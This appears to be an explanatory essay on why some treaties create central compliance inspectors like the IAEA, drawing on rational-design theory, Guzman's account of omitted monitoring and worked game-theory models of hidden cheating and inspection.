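# When International Agreements Need a Central Inspector

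## What a central inspector is, and what it means to need one

States that sign an agreement cannot always see whether the others are complying. A government may promise to give up a weapons programme, cut factory emissions or compensate injured foreign workers as it does its own citizens, and the other parties then have to find out whether it has. Some treaties give that job to a central inspector, which is a single body, separate from the parties' governments, that itself gathers or checks evidence of compliance. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff inspect nuclear facilities under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many treaties have no central inspector, and many have no monitoring at all.

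One explanation of the difference, called rational design, is that states build institutions to fit the problems they face. On this view, states turn to a central monitor when each could gain by cheating and cheating is hard to see, and they can do without one when they only disagree about which rule to adopt. Proposals for agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are a new application of the argument.

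### How parties find out

Scholars have long treated information about compliance as one of the main things international institutions supply. But Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, complained that little work specified where the information comes from, and the possible sources differ a great deal.

The cheapest way to monitor compliance is self-reporting, in which states provide information about their own compliance. Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, report on the measures they have taken to respect the rights it lists. *Trust but Verify* (Abbott 1993) calls this assurance, in which a state works to inform others about itself, and distinguishes it from verification, in which a state seeks information about others. The weakness of assurance is that a government with something to conceal can leave it out of its report.

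Under mutual inspection, the parties check each other directly, without a third body. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, let each side send its own inspectors to the other's bases.

States can also watch from outside with tools such as satellites and seismic sensors. Diplomats call these tools national technical means, a phrase that *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A seismic station can detect an underground nuclear test in another country without that country's permission. Such tools suit the states that can afford them, but SIPRI reports that many other states would prefer an international system.

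Private parties are another source of information about violations. An investment treaty between the United States and El Salvador lets a firm from one country that has invested in the other take a complaint to an arbitral panel or a national court. The firm knows when a government has mistreated it, so neither state has to search for violations.

A central inspector is the remaining possibility, and in practice it rarely works alone. The IAEA starts with what states declare about their own nuclear material, then checks those declarations. States with satellites keep using them even when an agency is also inspecting.

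"Centralisation" and "delegated monitoring" are easy to confuse with "central inspector". *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) uses "centralisation" to mean giving any important task to one focal body, including collecting information, bargaining, judging or enforcing. The International Monetary Fund centralises information by gathering and publishing figures on its members' balance of payments, and the World Bank centralises bargaining when its specialists negotiate loans. "Delegated monitoring", the term used in the treaty data, means monitoring by anyone other than the member states. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010), a draft paper based on a random sample of treaties, narrows centralisation to delegated monitoring and counts firms and individuals as outside monitors. In the sample, non-state actors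 monitor 28 investment agreements, and the monitors include individuals in 27 of them. Evidence that states delegate monitoring therefore does not by itself show that they create inspectors.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Monitoring needs something to trigger it, whoever does it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the United States Congress to oversee government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings as examples, and describe all of these as costly. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to monitor agencies on its behalf, and waits for them to report problems.

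Koremenos and Raustiala apply the distinction between police patrols and fire alarms to treaties. A police patrol is regular checking. A fire alarm is checking that starts when someone complains, and in their version the complainant may be another state or a private party. The environmental side agreement to NAFTA, the former North American trade pact, had a fire alarm that let individuals and campaign groups bring claims of violation to a joint body, which could investigate and publish a report.

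Alarms shift the work of searching from governments to people who already have the information. Patrols probably deter better where a cheat can hide the evidence. Koremenos and Raustiala explain this by comparing police officers, who patrol because criminals get away, with fire brigades, who mostly stay at the station because fires don't escape or go out without leaving evidence. They rank behaviour by how visible it is. Everyone can see an above-ground nuclear test, so no treaty system has to report it. A trade barrier disguised as a safety rule is obscure to most people, but the importer whose goods it stops knows about it, so an alarm is enough. Hardly anyone finds a secret chemical weapons plant by chance, so finding one probably takes regular inspection by specialists.

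An agreement can use patrols without a central inspector, or alarms with one. Under the International Coffee Agreement, the importing states did the patrolling by demanding a certificate of origin with each shipment and forwarding the information to the coffee organisation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has yet to enter into force, combines a fire alarm with central inspectors. Any party can request an on-site inspection, and inspectors from the treaty's own organisation would carry it out.

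### Finding out, judging and punishing

Monitoring produces evidence. Someone must then decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation, and someone must respond if it does. Official language tends to treat gathering evidence and judging it as one task. For example, a United Nations panel of government experts defined verification as collecting and analysing information in order to reach a judgement, a definition that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* lists detecting violations and securing consequences for them as separate tasks, and points to the difficulty governments had with both when Iran failed to meet its safeguards obligations.

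Different bodies can carry out these tasks. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), panels judge disputes centrally, but the organisation cannot punish anyone itself. It authorises the injured member to retaliate within set limits, and that member bears the cost. Under the OECD's 1998 convention against bribery, central inspectors check that states police their own firms, and national courts apply the law. So a central inspector need not have the power to punish, but it may still matter. Koremenos and colleagues argue that exposure alone can damage a government's reputation abroad or its standing at home.

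### Cheating and disagreeing

The case for an inspector depends on why states would break an agreement. Koremenos and colleagues define the enforcement problem as the strength of each party's incentive to cheat on a given agreement. That incentive can be strong even when the agreement benefits every party, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Suppose two states have agreed to limit a weapon, with the payoffs below (State 1's listed first).

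| | State 2 complies | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 complies** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **State 1 cheats** | 5, −5 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 complies, State 1 gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If State 2 cheats, State 1 gets 1 by cheating and −5 by complying. State 1 does better by cheating either way, and State 2 faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

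The two states can sustain compliance if they meet every year and each complies until it sees the other cheat, after which both cheat for good. Each values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* (the discount factor) of the same payoff this year. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. Koremenos and colleagues propose this minimum value of *d* as the measure of how severe an enforcement problem is. If the payoff to a lone cheat rises from 5 to 9, for example, the minimum rises to three quarters, and states that were patient enough to comply before may now cheat.

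Repetition can keep states honest only if each state sees what the other did. Uncertainty about behaviour is the difficulty of telling whether other parties are complying. In the same example, suppose cheating comes to light only after two years, and the victim cannot infer it from its own losses, as with a hidden weapon that does no harm until someone uses it. The cheat now gets 5 for two years, and the minimum *d* rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If cheating never comes to light, a state that cheats alone gets 5 every year instead of 3, so no amount of patience will keep it honest.

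Choosing a technical standard is a different sort of problem. Say two states want to connect their telephone networks and must agree on standard A or standard B. State 1's industry already leans towards A and State 2's towards B.

| | State 2 adopts A | State 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 adopts A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a distribution problem, a disagreement over which of several mutually beneficial agreements to adopt. The bargaining may be long and bitter, and it would be worse if the gap between 3 and 2 were wider. But once the two states settle on A, neither gains by departing from it. If State 1 abandons A on its own, its payoff falls from 3 to 0. If State 2 does so, its payoff falls from 2 to 0, even though A was not its first choice. An inspector would therefore be looking for secret departures that neither government has a reason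 to make. A central body may still help the two states choose a standard.

The argument depends on the zero payoffs for a state that departs from the standard alone. If a state could secretly skip an expensive part of the standard and keep its benefits, it would do better by doing so than by complying, and the enforcement problem would return. Most real agreements involve both coordination and enforcement problems. The states that negotiated limits on ozone-destroying chemicals had to decide whose industries would bear the cost, and whatever they decided, each had reason to leave the cuts to the others.

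Temptation and concealment can also occur separately, which is why the theory needs both terms. Koremenos and Raustiala discuss an old labour convention that promises foreign workers equal compensation for accidents. Each state wants its own citizens treated well abroad but would rather not spend money on foreigners at home, so there is an enforcement problem. There is also uncertainty about behaviour, because outsiders can read a country's laws but cannot easily see whether officials apply them. Compliance with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is extremely hard to observe too, but one government's abuses do not make another want to abuse its own citizens. Koremenos and Raustiala therefore code the Covenant as having uncertainty about behaviour but no enforcement problem. That coding is debatable, since a government may well be tempted to break such a promise for domestic reasons,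 but it does distinguish the difficulty of observing compliance from the incentive to break the agreement.

Some uncertainty is about intentions rather than behaviour. Koremenos and colleagues observe that in the later Cold War, the superpowers knew a good deal about each other's forces but much less about each other's intentions. An inspector can count missiles but would find it harder to report what their owner wants them for.

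### Three meanings of "need"

Someone who says that an arms treaty needs a central inspector may mean that states facing this kind of problem tend to create one, that cooperation would fail without one, or that an inspector, once created, works. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Whether states tend to create inspectors is an empirical question. Coded samples of treaties provide the most direct evidence, since a researcher can check whether monitoring bodies are more common where cheating is tempting and hidden. Case studies of negotiations add the reasons that governments had at the time. In their work on rational design, Koremenos and colleagues expect more centralisation as the problem gets worse, but they don't claim that an inspector must appear above some threshold. The baseline may stay quite low because governments guard their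 sovereignty. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman points out that states routinely leave out monitoring even though it makes their promises more credible. When a treaty has no inspector, the parties may not have required one, or they may have preferred a promise they could more easily break.

Treaty samples are much less useful for judging whether cooperation would fail without an inspector, because they include only the agreements that states concluded and omit talks that collapsed over inspection. Researchers can instead use formal models to work out when a bargain survives without an inspector, or run laboratory experiments that vary how much the players can see. They can also study failed negotiations and agreements that held without an inspector. Agreements that held challenge any strict version of the claim that cooperation needs an inspector, though satellites or another substitute may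 have been doing the inspector's job.

States can need a central inspector in order to cooperate and still not create one. Inspection intrusive enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that an adversary can exploit, a difficulty known as the transparency-security trade-off. Two governments might therefore both want a deal and both see that it cannot last without inspection, yet still refuse to let inspectors in.

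The evidence on whether inspectors work is what they have found, what they have missed, and what governments have done with their findings. *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions* (Sanchez and Urpelainen, 2014) notes that scholars commonly assume international monitors report accurately what they gather. That assumption deserves checking, because a monitor has its own staff and budget and depends on member states. Even an accurate report does little if governments refuse to accept it. Inkstick's *Arms Control in Today's Disinformation Environment* argues that Russia's conduct over Syria has already damaged the trust that bodies such as the chemical weapons inspectorate depend on.

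A clean record is also hard to interpret. Chayes (2006) gives verification two functions, reassurance and deterrence. An inspector may find no violations because it deters them or because it is too incompetent to detect them. Koremenos and Raustiala note that states often sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, in which case compliance will be high whether or not anybody inspects.

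## The rational-design theory and its rivals

International institutions differ widely. Most bilateral treaties have no organisation behind them, while some European Union members have given up national control of their currency. To explain such differences, Koremenos and colleagues describe an institution by five features: who may join, which issues it covers, how centralised it is, who controls it and how flexible it is. They offer sixteen conjectures, each linking one feature of a problem to one feature of an institution. The prediction that hidden cheating leads to central monitoring comes from the four conjectures about centralisation.

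### What the theory assumes

The theory rests on four assumptions. States design institutions on purpose, to advance their joint interests. They care enough about future gains for cooperation to be possible. Setting up and running an institution takes resources. And states are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble that is worth the same on average.

Other schools of international relations dispute the idea of purposeful design. Realists see institutions as little more than reflections of state power, while constructivists credit them with an independent role in spreading norms. Koremenos and colleagues reply to the realists that states would not fight so hard over design if it made no difference. Japan and Germany, for example, have never reversed the decision of 1944–45 that denied them permanent seats on the UN Security Council, even though their power has grown since.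 Purposeful design also doesn't require great foresight at the founding, because governments can choose among existing institutions. The countries that generate most patents took intellectual property to the WTO instead of the existing specialist organisation because the WTO was better at enforcement.

The other three assumptions explain why the theory sets no threshold for centralisation. If states value the future, they can often cooperate without a central body, so the theorist has to show what one adds. Because institutions cost money, states won't pay for one that adds nothing. Because they are risk-averse, they are also wary of an agency that might waste resources or expand its authority. Each conjecture is therefore a comparison, with everything else held equal. Koremenos and colleagues call the sixteen claims conjectures because they did not derive them formally, though they point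 to closely related results that other scholars had derived.

### Four reasons to centralise

Centralisation should increase with uncertainty about behaviour (C1). When states rely on retaliation to keep each other honest, they gain less from their agreement if they can't observe each other's behaviour clearly. They will sometimes punish an honest partner if they respond to every suspicious sign, but they invite cheating if they let everything pass. A central source of information can help them establish what happened, whether a breach was deliberate or excusable, and whether a new tariff is a fresh violation or an authorised punishment for an old one.

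To illustrate C1, Koremenos and colleagues use a model of the law merchant, the system of private judges that served traders at medieval fairs. A trader might never again meet a stranger who had cheated him, and so might have no chance to retaliate. In the model, a central figure keeps a record of how traders have behaved and shares it with anyone considering a deal with them. A trader who cheats one person can then lose business with others, which gives him a reason to be honest with everyone. The same figure settles disputes and awards damages. He does not have to look for fraud himself, because traders find out when they have been cheated and can come to him.

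Centralisation should also increase with uncertainty about the state of the world (C2), meaning the consequences of states' actions, which can be uncertain even when nobody is cheating. The governments that claim the Spratly Islands, for example, don't know how much oil lies there or what it will be worth. When states share such ignorance, they can save money by investigating together, as they do when they coordinate research in Antarctica. Sharing information is harder when a state would benefit from everyone else's but has reasons to withhold or distort its own. A central body can then structure the exchange so that states reveal more of the truth.

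The third conjecture (C3) is that centralisation increases with the number of actors. Part of the reason is that bargaining takes more work. Ten states that negotiate in pairs need 45 negotiations, and 190 states need almost 18,000. Punishment also becomes harder to organise. In a large group, retaliation by the victim alone may be too weak a threat, so cooperation may depend on every member punishing a cheat, including members the cheat never harmed. They all have to hear about the offence, and informing everyone takes time and effort. The political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a "director" who collects reports and announces who has misbehaved. The director cannot punish anyone himself, but the others learn from his announcement whom to punish. Koremenos and colleagues see the International Coffee Organization, which put together the importing countries' reports on shipments, as a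 director of this kind.

Finally, centralisation should increase with the severity of the enforcement problem (C4). Even two states with perfect information about each other may fail to cooperate if the gain from cheating is large enough, and they may then want a third party to judge and enforce their agreement. Governments seldom hand over strong coercive powers, so most of the examples involve something milder. An organisation can withhold resources, as the World Bank can from poorer states, or expel members who do not contribute their share. The legal scholar Eric Posner showed that a central body might need little competence. He imagined a court that can establish only whether an agreement existed, not who broke it. Such a court can still help because both parties lose reputation if the agreement collapses, whoever was at fault, so each has more reason to keep it going.

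C4 alone supports having a judge or an enforcer. An inspector adds little if everyone can already see the cheating, so the case for inspection comes mainly from C1.

### Disagreements over the rule

None of the sixteen conjectures links centralisation to distribution problems, in which states disagree about which agreement to adopt. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to use other features of the institution to address these problems.

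States can widen the membership. When two states divide a benefit, each may see the other's gain as its own loss, but that concern fades quickly as more states join. Extra members also make more trades possible, since a state that does badly against one partner can do well against another. States can also add issues to the bargain, so that those who gain on one issue compensate those who lose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. A third option is to make the agreement more flexible. States bargain harder over a longer deal because the result will bind them for longer. A shorter deal, or one with a date for renegotiation, lowers the stakes. Commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years before the parties have to negotiate again.

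The conjectures do not link distribution problems to centralization, but they hold everything else equal, so states with a distribution problem may still have a central body for other reasons. Koremenos and colleagues say that technical standards, for example, pose no enforcement problem at all, yet in discussing C3 they credit two central bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Accounting Standards Committee, with valuable work coordinating standards.

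A central body can have a role other than inspection. The law merchant kept records, Calvert's director passes on news, and a standards organisation helps its members converge on a common standard.

Distribution problems, or disagreements over an agreement's terms, can also lead to monitoring indirectly. They can lead states to add flexibility, such as an escape clause that lets a state suspend its obligations in hard times. States are tempted to invoke such a clause when times are not hard, and Koremenos and colleagues suggest that large groups may add a central monitor to keep that temptation in check.

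### Hidden behaviour and the temptation to cheat

Koremenos and colleagues treat concealment and temptation as separate causes in C1 and C4. They recognise that the two together are substantially worse than either alone, but leave the combination out of their conjectures for simplicity.

In *Information and International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) argue that states worry about hidden behaviour mainly when a partner would gain by cheating. They predict that high uncertainty about behaviour makes some form of monitoring more likely, and that strong, delegated monitoring becomes more likely when there is also a reason to defect.

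Rational-design theorists count four problems as reasons to defect. The most obvious is the enforcement problem. The second is uncertainty about preferences, because a partner whose aims are unclear may turn out to want to cheat. The third is uncertainty about the state of the world, because a shock may later make compliance unattractive. The fourth is a commitment problem, in which a government wants to bind itself or its successors.

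One treaty can involve several of these problems at once. Koremenos and Raustiala describe an investment agreement between the United Kingdom and Bangladesh. After the military coups of the 1970s, Bangladesh wanted to reassure foreign investors by binding any future regime, which is a commitment problem. There was an enforcement problem too, because each state would do best if it were free to nationalise the other's investments while its own were protected. Nobody could foresee, also, how political shocks would affect the deal's value.

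The refinement fits technical standards better than C1 does, since it explains why states might ignore departures that are hard to see. Its weakness is that it lists too many conditions. Future shocks can upset almost any agreement, so if uncertainty about the state of the world is enough, the second prediction is nearly the same as the claim that hidden behaviour leads to delegated monitoring whatever the incentives. The version limited to the enforcement problem is more informative because it is easier to prove wrong, and it can be tested on the coded treaties.

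### When the victims can see for themselves

Koremenos and colleagues argue that states turn to a central body when they cannot observe each other. Dai points out, however, that many treaty organisations have no mandate to monitor compliance. She explains why monitoring arrangements differ by asking who suffers when a state breaks the rules and what those victims can see.

In Dai's account, the design of a monitoring system depends on whether governments share the victims' interests and whether victims can monitor with little effort. Governments that share those interests have reason to build an effective system for detecting violations. How easily victims can monitor depends on how apparent the violation is and how readily they can identify who caused it. Where monitoring is easy for them, Dai expects a less centralised system, because the information already exists and the institution only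 has to receive it.

Her comparison of the International Monetary Fund with the WTO, as Koremenos and Raustiala summarise it, illustrates this. When a member breaks the IMF's rules, the victims are creditor states. Because these victims are governments, the interests of victims and governments match, and creditors badly want monitoring. But they cannot easily detect violations on their own, so they rely on a strong central system. In trade, the victims are often private producers, who can detect violations themselves. The WTO can therefore rely on dispute settlement, in which governments bring cases, alongside a central review of members' trade policies.

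The WTO also has a central review, so the contrast is one of degree. The assumption that victims can easily detect trade violations may also hold better for some countries than others. *Information gaps, information systems and the WTO's trade policy review mechanism* (Ghosh 2008) calls lack of information a severe barrier to developing countries' participation in the trade regime. An exporter in a poor country may know that its goods are stuck at a border without knowing whether the rule that stopped them is illegal. If so, poorer members need the central review more than richer ones do.

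Raustiala's account, which he first developed for NAFTA's environmental side agreement, also depends on who has the information. He ranks behaviour by how visible it is, along a continuum of observability, and his joint paper with Koremenos draws three predictions from this ranking. It predicts that states will rely on self-help, watching each other by their own means, when conduct is widely observable. The agreement will contain a fire alarm when victims know about the conduct, and a police patrol when the conduct is secret.

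A behaviour's place on the continuum can change even if the behaviour itself doesn't. Governments now use satellites to track whaling boats on the high seas, which makes whaling easier to observe for any state with access to the images. A treaty that once needed patrols might therefore later manage without them. The continuum is also harder to test at its open end. States often use their own means of observation without mentioning them in a treaty, so a treaty may lack monitoring provisions either because every state can already observe the behaviour or because no state is monitoring it.

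### Why states leave monitoring out

States often make agreements that lack some or all of the features that would make their promises more credible: formal treaty status, binding dispute settlement and monitoring. This is surprising because states have no court to enforce most of their promises, and firms usually want a court to be able to enforce their contracts. Guzman (2003) argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that states omit these features because of what happens after a violation.

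A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, which leaves their combined wealth unchanged. A state that breaks an international agreement mostly loses reputation, and its partner does not collect what it loses. If Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, governments around the world would trust Russia less, but the United States would gain almost nothing. Either party to an agreement might later break it, so anything that raises the penalty for a violation also raises the combined loss the two can expect when they negotiate.

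Monitoring raises that penalty because it makes violations more likely to be discovered. Its value depends on how the parties would behave. If they would comply anyway, they pay for a monitor and get nothing in return. If the fear of exposure would persuade a state to comply, monitoring brings a gain. If a state is going to cheat regardless, the agreement fails anyway, and monitoring adds a reputational loss.

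Guzman's numerical example concerns dispute settlement, but he says the analysis of monitoring would be identical. Two states each receive 5 if both comply. Circumstances vary, and for simplicity he assumes they affect both states alike, so either both comply or both cheat. If both cheat, each gets 0 without a monitor. With a monitor, each also loses reputation worth 2 and so gets −2. Without a monitor, the chance that both comply is 50%, so each state's expected payoff is 2.5.

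Suppose a monitor would raise the chance of compliance to 60%. Each state can then expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, and both are better off without the monitor, even though it would make them more honest. If the monitor would raise the chance to 70%, each can expect 2.9, and both want it. The break-even point is a little over 64%.

The improvement needed also depends on how likely compliance is without a monitor. With the same payoffs, a monitor is worth having if it adds at least about 6 percentage points to an 80% chance of compliance, but it has to add about 23 points if the chance is 20%. In this example, states that expect to cheat therefore find a monitor harder to justify than states that expect to comply.

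Guzman also points out that states have alternatives to monitoring, such as promising less. He imagines an ambitious agreement worth 100 to the parties together, with a 50% chance of a violation that would cost them 30, so its expected value is 85. A weaker version is worth 95, but the chance of violation drops to 10%, so its expected value is 92 and the parties choose it. An agreement that asks little and has no inspector may therefore be the best its parties could do, even if both were sincere.

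This account differs from that of Koremenos and colleagues, who attribute states' reluctance to centralise partly to risk aversion. Guzman doubts that risk aversion can explain weak commitments. A state has so many agreements that bad luck in one should be offset by good luck in others, and a clause that makes compliance more likely may reduce the risk. If a state fears hard times, an escape clause would address that fear more precisely than a generally weaker commitment.

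Guzman acknowledges a gap in his own explanation. If the problem with penalties is that they destroy value, states could agree to pay each other money damages instead, and he cannot say why they so rarely do. States sometimes have a partial substitute for damages. A state that responds to a violation by withdrawing its own compliance saves the cost of complying, and the violator loses the benefit, so part of the penalty is a transfer. Guzman's argument against monitoring should be weaker wherever that response is available.

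### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts have much in common. In all of them, rational states weigh benefits against costs. Guzman also provisionally predicts that states will use credibility-enhancing devices more in multilateral agreements than in bilateral ones, which matches C3. The accounts differ over particular kinds of case.

One such case is conduct that its victims can see but others can't, such as a disguised trade barrier. Koremenos and Raustiala note that the original theory treats this as high uncertainty about behaviour, because only a few actors have the information. C1 therefore points towards centralisation. Dai expects the opposite, and Raustiala's continuum predicts a fire alarm. Treaty data that count private firms as outside monitors can hide this disagreement, because an investment treaty with no inspector will appear to support the prediction of centralisation.

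The theories also make different predictions about conduct that is secret but that no state is tempted to engage in. On its own, C1 predicts more centralisation. The continuum, which ignores incentives, predicts police patrols. The refined theory predicts no strong monitoring. Routine inspections for secret departures from a coordination standard would therefore be evidence against the refined theory.

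When the conduct is tempting but in plain view, C4 predicts centralisation, while the continuum predicts self-help. The two predictions are compatible if the central body is a court or an enforcer and states do the monitoring themselves. A central inspector would be surprising if the continuum is right.

The theories conflict most sharply when cheating is both tempting and secret. The refined theory predicts a strong outside monitor, and the continuum predicts a patrol. Dai would agree that monitoring should be central, provided that governments share the victims' interests. But in Guzman's provisional list, monitoring and similar devices appear more often where violation is unlikely and where the stakes of compliance are low. A strong temptation usually makes violation more likely, so Guzman's list implies that monitoring is less common in the cases where the refined theory predicts a strong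 monitor.

Whether the two theories agree depends on how much an inspector would change behaviour. Guzman also expects states to choose monitoring if would-be cheats would comply once someone was watching, but he expects states to leave the inspector out if they would cheat anyway. Anyone testing the theories would need to know what the negotiators believed about deterrence, which is rarely clear from the text of a treaty.

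The transparency-security trade-off, which neither theory develops, can also explain why an agreement has no inspector. Koremenos and colleagues mention that states hesitate to disclose information that could make them vulnerable, but they use this to explain why uncertainty is so common. States may also refuse inspection for the same reason.

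## Models and laboratory experiments on hidden cheating

How much an inspector changes behaviour depends on how tempting it is to cheat, how often inspections detect cheating and how often they wrongly implicate an honest state. A small model can show how these factors combine. It changes the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state saw what the other had done, so that states rely instead on reports that may be wrong.

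### How much patience cooperation takes

Two states each receive *R* in a year when both comply and *P* in a year when both cheat. A state that cheats alone receives *T*. Neither can see what the other does, but both hear any report of a violation. A report comes with probability *p* in a year when one state cheats, and a false alarm comes with probability *q* in a year when both comply. After any report, true or false, both states cheat in every later year. As before, the discount factor *d* measures the states' patience.

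Call the value of a working agreement *V*. A state that complies gets *R* this year. Next year the agreement is either intact, and again worth *V*, or a false alarm has ended it. In that case the state gets *P* every year from then on, which is worth *P*/(1 − *d*). So

*V* = *R* + *d* [(1 − *q*)*V* + *q* × *P*/(1 − *d*)]

A state that cheats this year and complies afterwards gets *T* at once but runs a higher risk of a report:

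*T* + *d* [(1 − *p*)*V* + *p* × *P*/(1 − *d*)]

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the immediate gain from cheating is no larger than the expected loss:

*T* − *R* ≤ *d* (*p* − *q*) [*V* − *P*/(1 − *d*)]

The term in square brackets is what a working agreement is worth beyond permanent mutual cheating. From the equation for *V*, it equals (*R* − *P*)/[1 − *d*(1 − *q*)]. Substituting this and solving for *d* gives the minimum patience that cooperation needs:

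*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / [(*T* − *R*)(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)(*R* − *P*)]

If it doesn't pay to cheat for one year, it doesn't pay to cheat for several, so this condition is enough.

The table below uses the earlier payoffs, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, with a moderate and a strong temptation to cheat. The values of *p* and *q* are invented, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real treaty.

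| Minimum *d* | Perfect observation (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) | Weak observation (*p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.1) | Inspector (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***T* = 5** | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| ***T* = 10** | 0.78 | above 1: cooperation impossible | 0.86 |

When the temptation to cheat is moderate, an inspector makes cooperation possible for much less patient states. Under weak observation, no state is patient enough to resist the strong temptation, because it would have to value next year's payoff more than this year's. An inspector brings the required weight on next year's payoff, relative to this year's, below 1, so sufficiently patient states can cooperate. The model therefore fits the view that hidden behaviour matters most when the incentive to cheat is strong.

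False alarms make cooperation impossible in the middle column. If *q* were zero, a 30% chance of detection would be enough to sustain cooperation even at *T* = 10, as long as *d* was at least 0.92. An inspector who catches more cheats by accusing more honest states can therefore do harm. If the inspector still reports 80% of violations but raises a false alarm in 30% of honest years, the minimum *d* at *T* = 5 rises from 0.59 to 0.83, and cooperation at *T* = 10 is impossible again.

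Permanent punishment after one report is also wasteful. Even if nobody ever cheats, a false alarm ends the agreement after ten years on average under weak observation, and after twenty with the inspector. Patient states can do better by letting some reports pass, and part of the value of better information is that it lets them be more lenient. With *T* = 5, *d* = 0.95 and an inspector, the states need to respond to only about one report in thirteen, picked at random, to make cheating unprofitable, and they keep about 93% of the gain from cooperation. Under weak observation, they have to respond to about one in two and keep only half of the gain.

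Patience and information can substitute for each other in much more general settings. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a limit on the strength of players' incentives. The limit depends on how heavily players discount the future, how precise monitoring is and how much their payoffs vary. It applies whether players share the same information or each sees something different.

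If *T* is below *R*, as with the telephone standards, a state that violates the agreement alone is immediately worse off, so states comply no matter how impatient they are, and no monitoring is needed.

### Why one body instead of many inspectors

The model doesn't specify who makes the reports. Two states that inspect each other's bases could raise *p* as much as an international agency could, so the numbers above support good inspection but don't by themselves justify a central inspector.

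One advantage of a central body is that it can issue a finding that everyone hears. The model assumed this when it let both states learn of every report. If each government instead has only its own private evidence, which is sometimes mistaken, cooperation is harder to sustain. When State 1 expects State 2 to comply and then sees a suspicious sign, it will probably attribute the sign to error. Retaliating would look to State 2 like unprovoked cheating and might start a feud, while ignoring the sign would preserve the agreement. But if State 1 ignores suspicious signs, State 2 has no reason to comply. Game theorists have found ways to sustain some cooperation with private evidence, but these methods require each player to respond to bad signs with carefully chosen probabilities. With a public finding, each state knows that the other has heard the same thing, so they can coordinate their response.

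The problem gets worse when many states take part and each can see only the overall result, such as rising pollution. *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) models this kind of problem as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Players who cooperate as long as others do can ease the problem without a central authority, but only if everyone can monitor perfectly how individual choices affect the group's payoff. This reciprocity works less well when monitoring is uncertain.

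*The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, a comment on an earlier article, corrects a mathematical error in it and concludes that the corrected result strengthens the case for central monitoring and enforcement. However, the improvement comes from a headquarters that detects and replaces untalented members, making the group more capable over time. A firm can do this with its staff, but a treaty body can't replace a careless member state with a more diligent one, so this part of the argument applies poorly to international agreements.

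A central body also reduces the number of inspection relationships. If ten states all inspect one another, each inspects nine others, which makes 90 relationships. A central body would have only ten. With 190 states, the figures are 35,910 and 190. With two states, a central body saves nothing, since there are two relationships either way. Larger groups could save effort without an agency by assigning each state to inspect one other, but the rest would have to trust the inspecting state's report.

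Neutrality matters because the other parties may discount reports from an inspector with a stake in the result. A government that inspects a rival may want a pretext for leaving the agreement, and one that inspects an ally may want to protect it. In the model, a true report that nobody believes has the same effect as no report, so *p* can stay low even if partisan inspectors find every violation. A body with no stake in the result should be easier to believe, although real agencies depend on their member states.

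### Will the inspector turn up?

An inspector who could find a violation may not look for it. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check. In the simple version below, a visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always reveals cheating in time to prevent harm. Undiscovered cheating lowers the payoff of the parties the inspector represents by 10. The inspected state's payoff comes first.

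| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **State cheats** | −8, −1 | 2, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never visits, the state cheats, which gives the inspector a reason to visit. If the inspector always visits, the state complies, and the visits waste money. In equilibrium both players act unpredictably. The inspector visits 20% of the time, which leaves the state indifferent between cheating and complying because the expected gain from cheating is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. The state cheats 10% of the time, which makes the expected harm from staying away equal to the cost of a visit.

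In this game, a harsher penalty leads to fewer inspections but doesn't reduce cheating. If a state that is caught loses 18 instead of 8, the inspector needs to visit only 10% of the time. The state still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends on the inspector's costs. Halving the cost of a visit would halve the rate of cheating.

The inspector does better by committing to a schedule in advance. The state always complies if it knows that the inspector will visit slightly more than 20% of the time whatever happens. The inspector spends about 0.2 a year on average and suffers no harm. Without the commitment, the average loss is 1. But the inspector has to keep to the schedule through years in which every visit finds nothing, and a government that reconsiders the expense annually may be tempted to skip the next visit. A standing agency with a fixed budget and a duty to inspect can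 probably keep to its schedule more easily.

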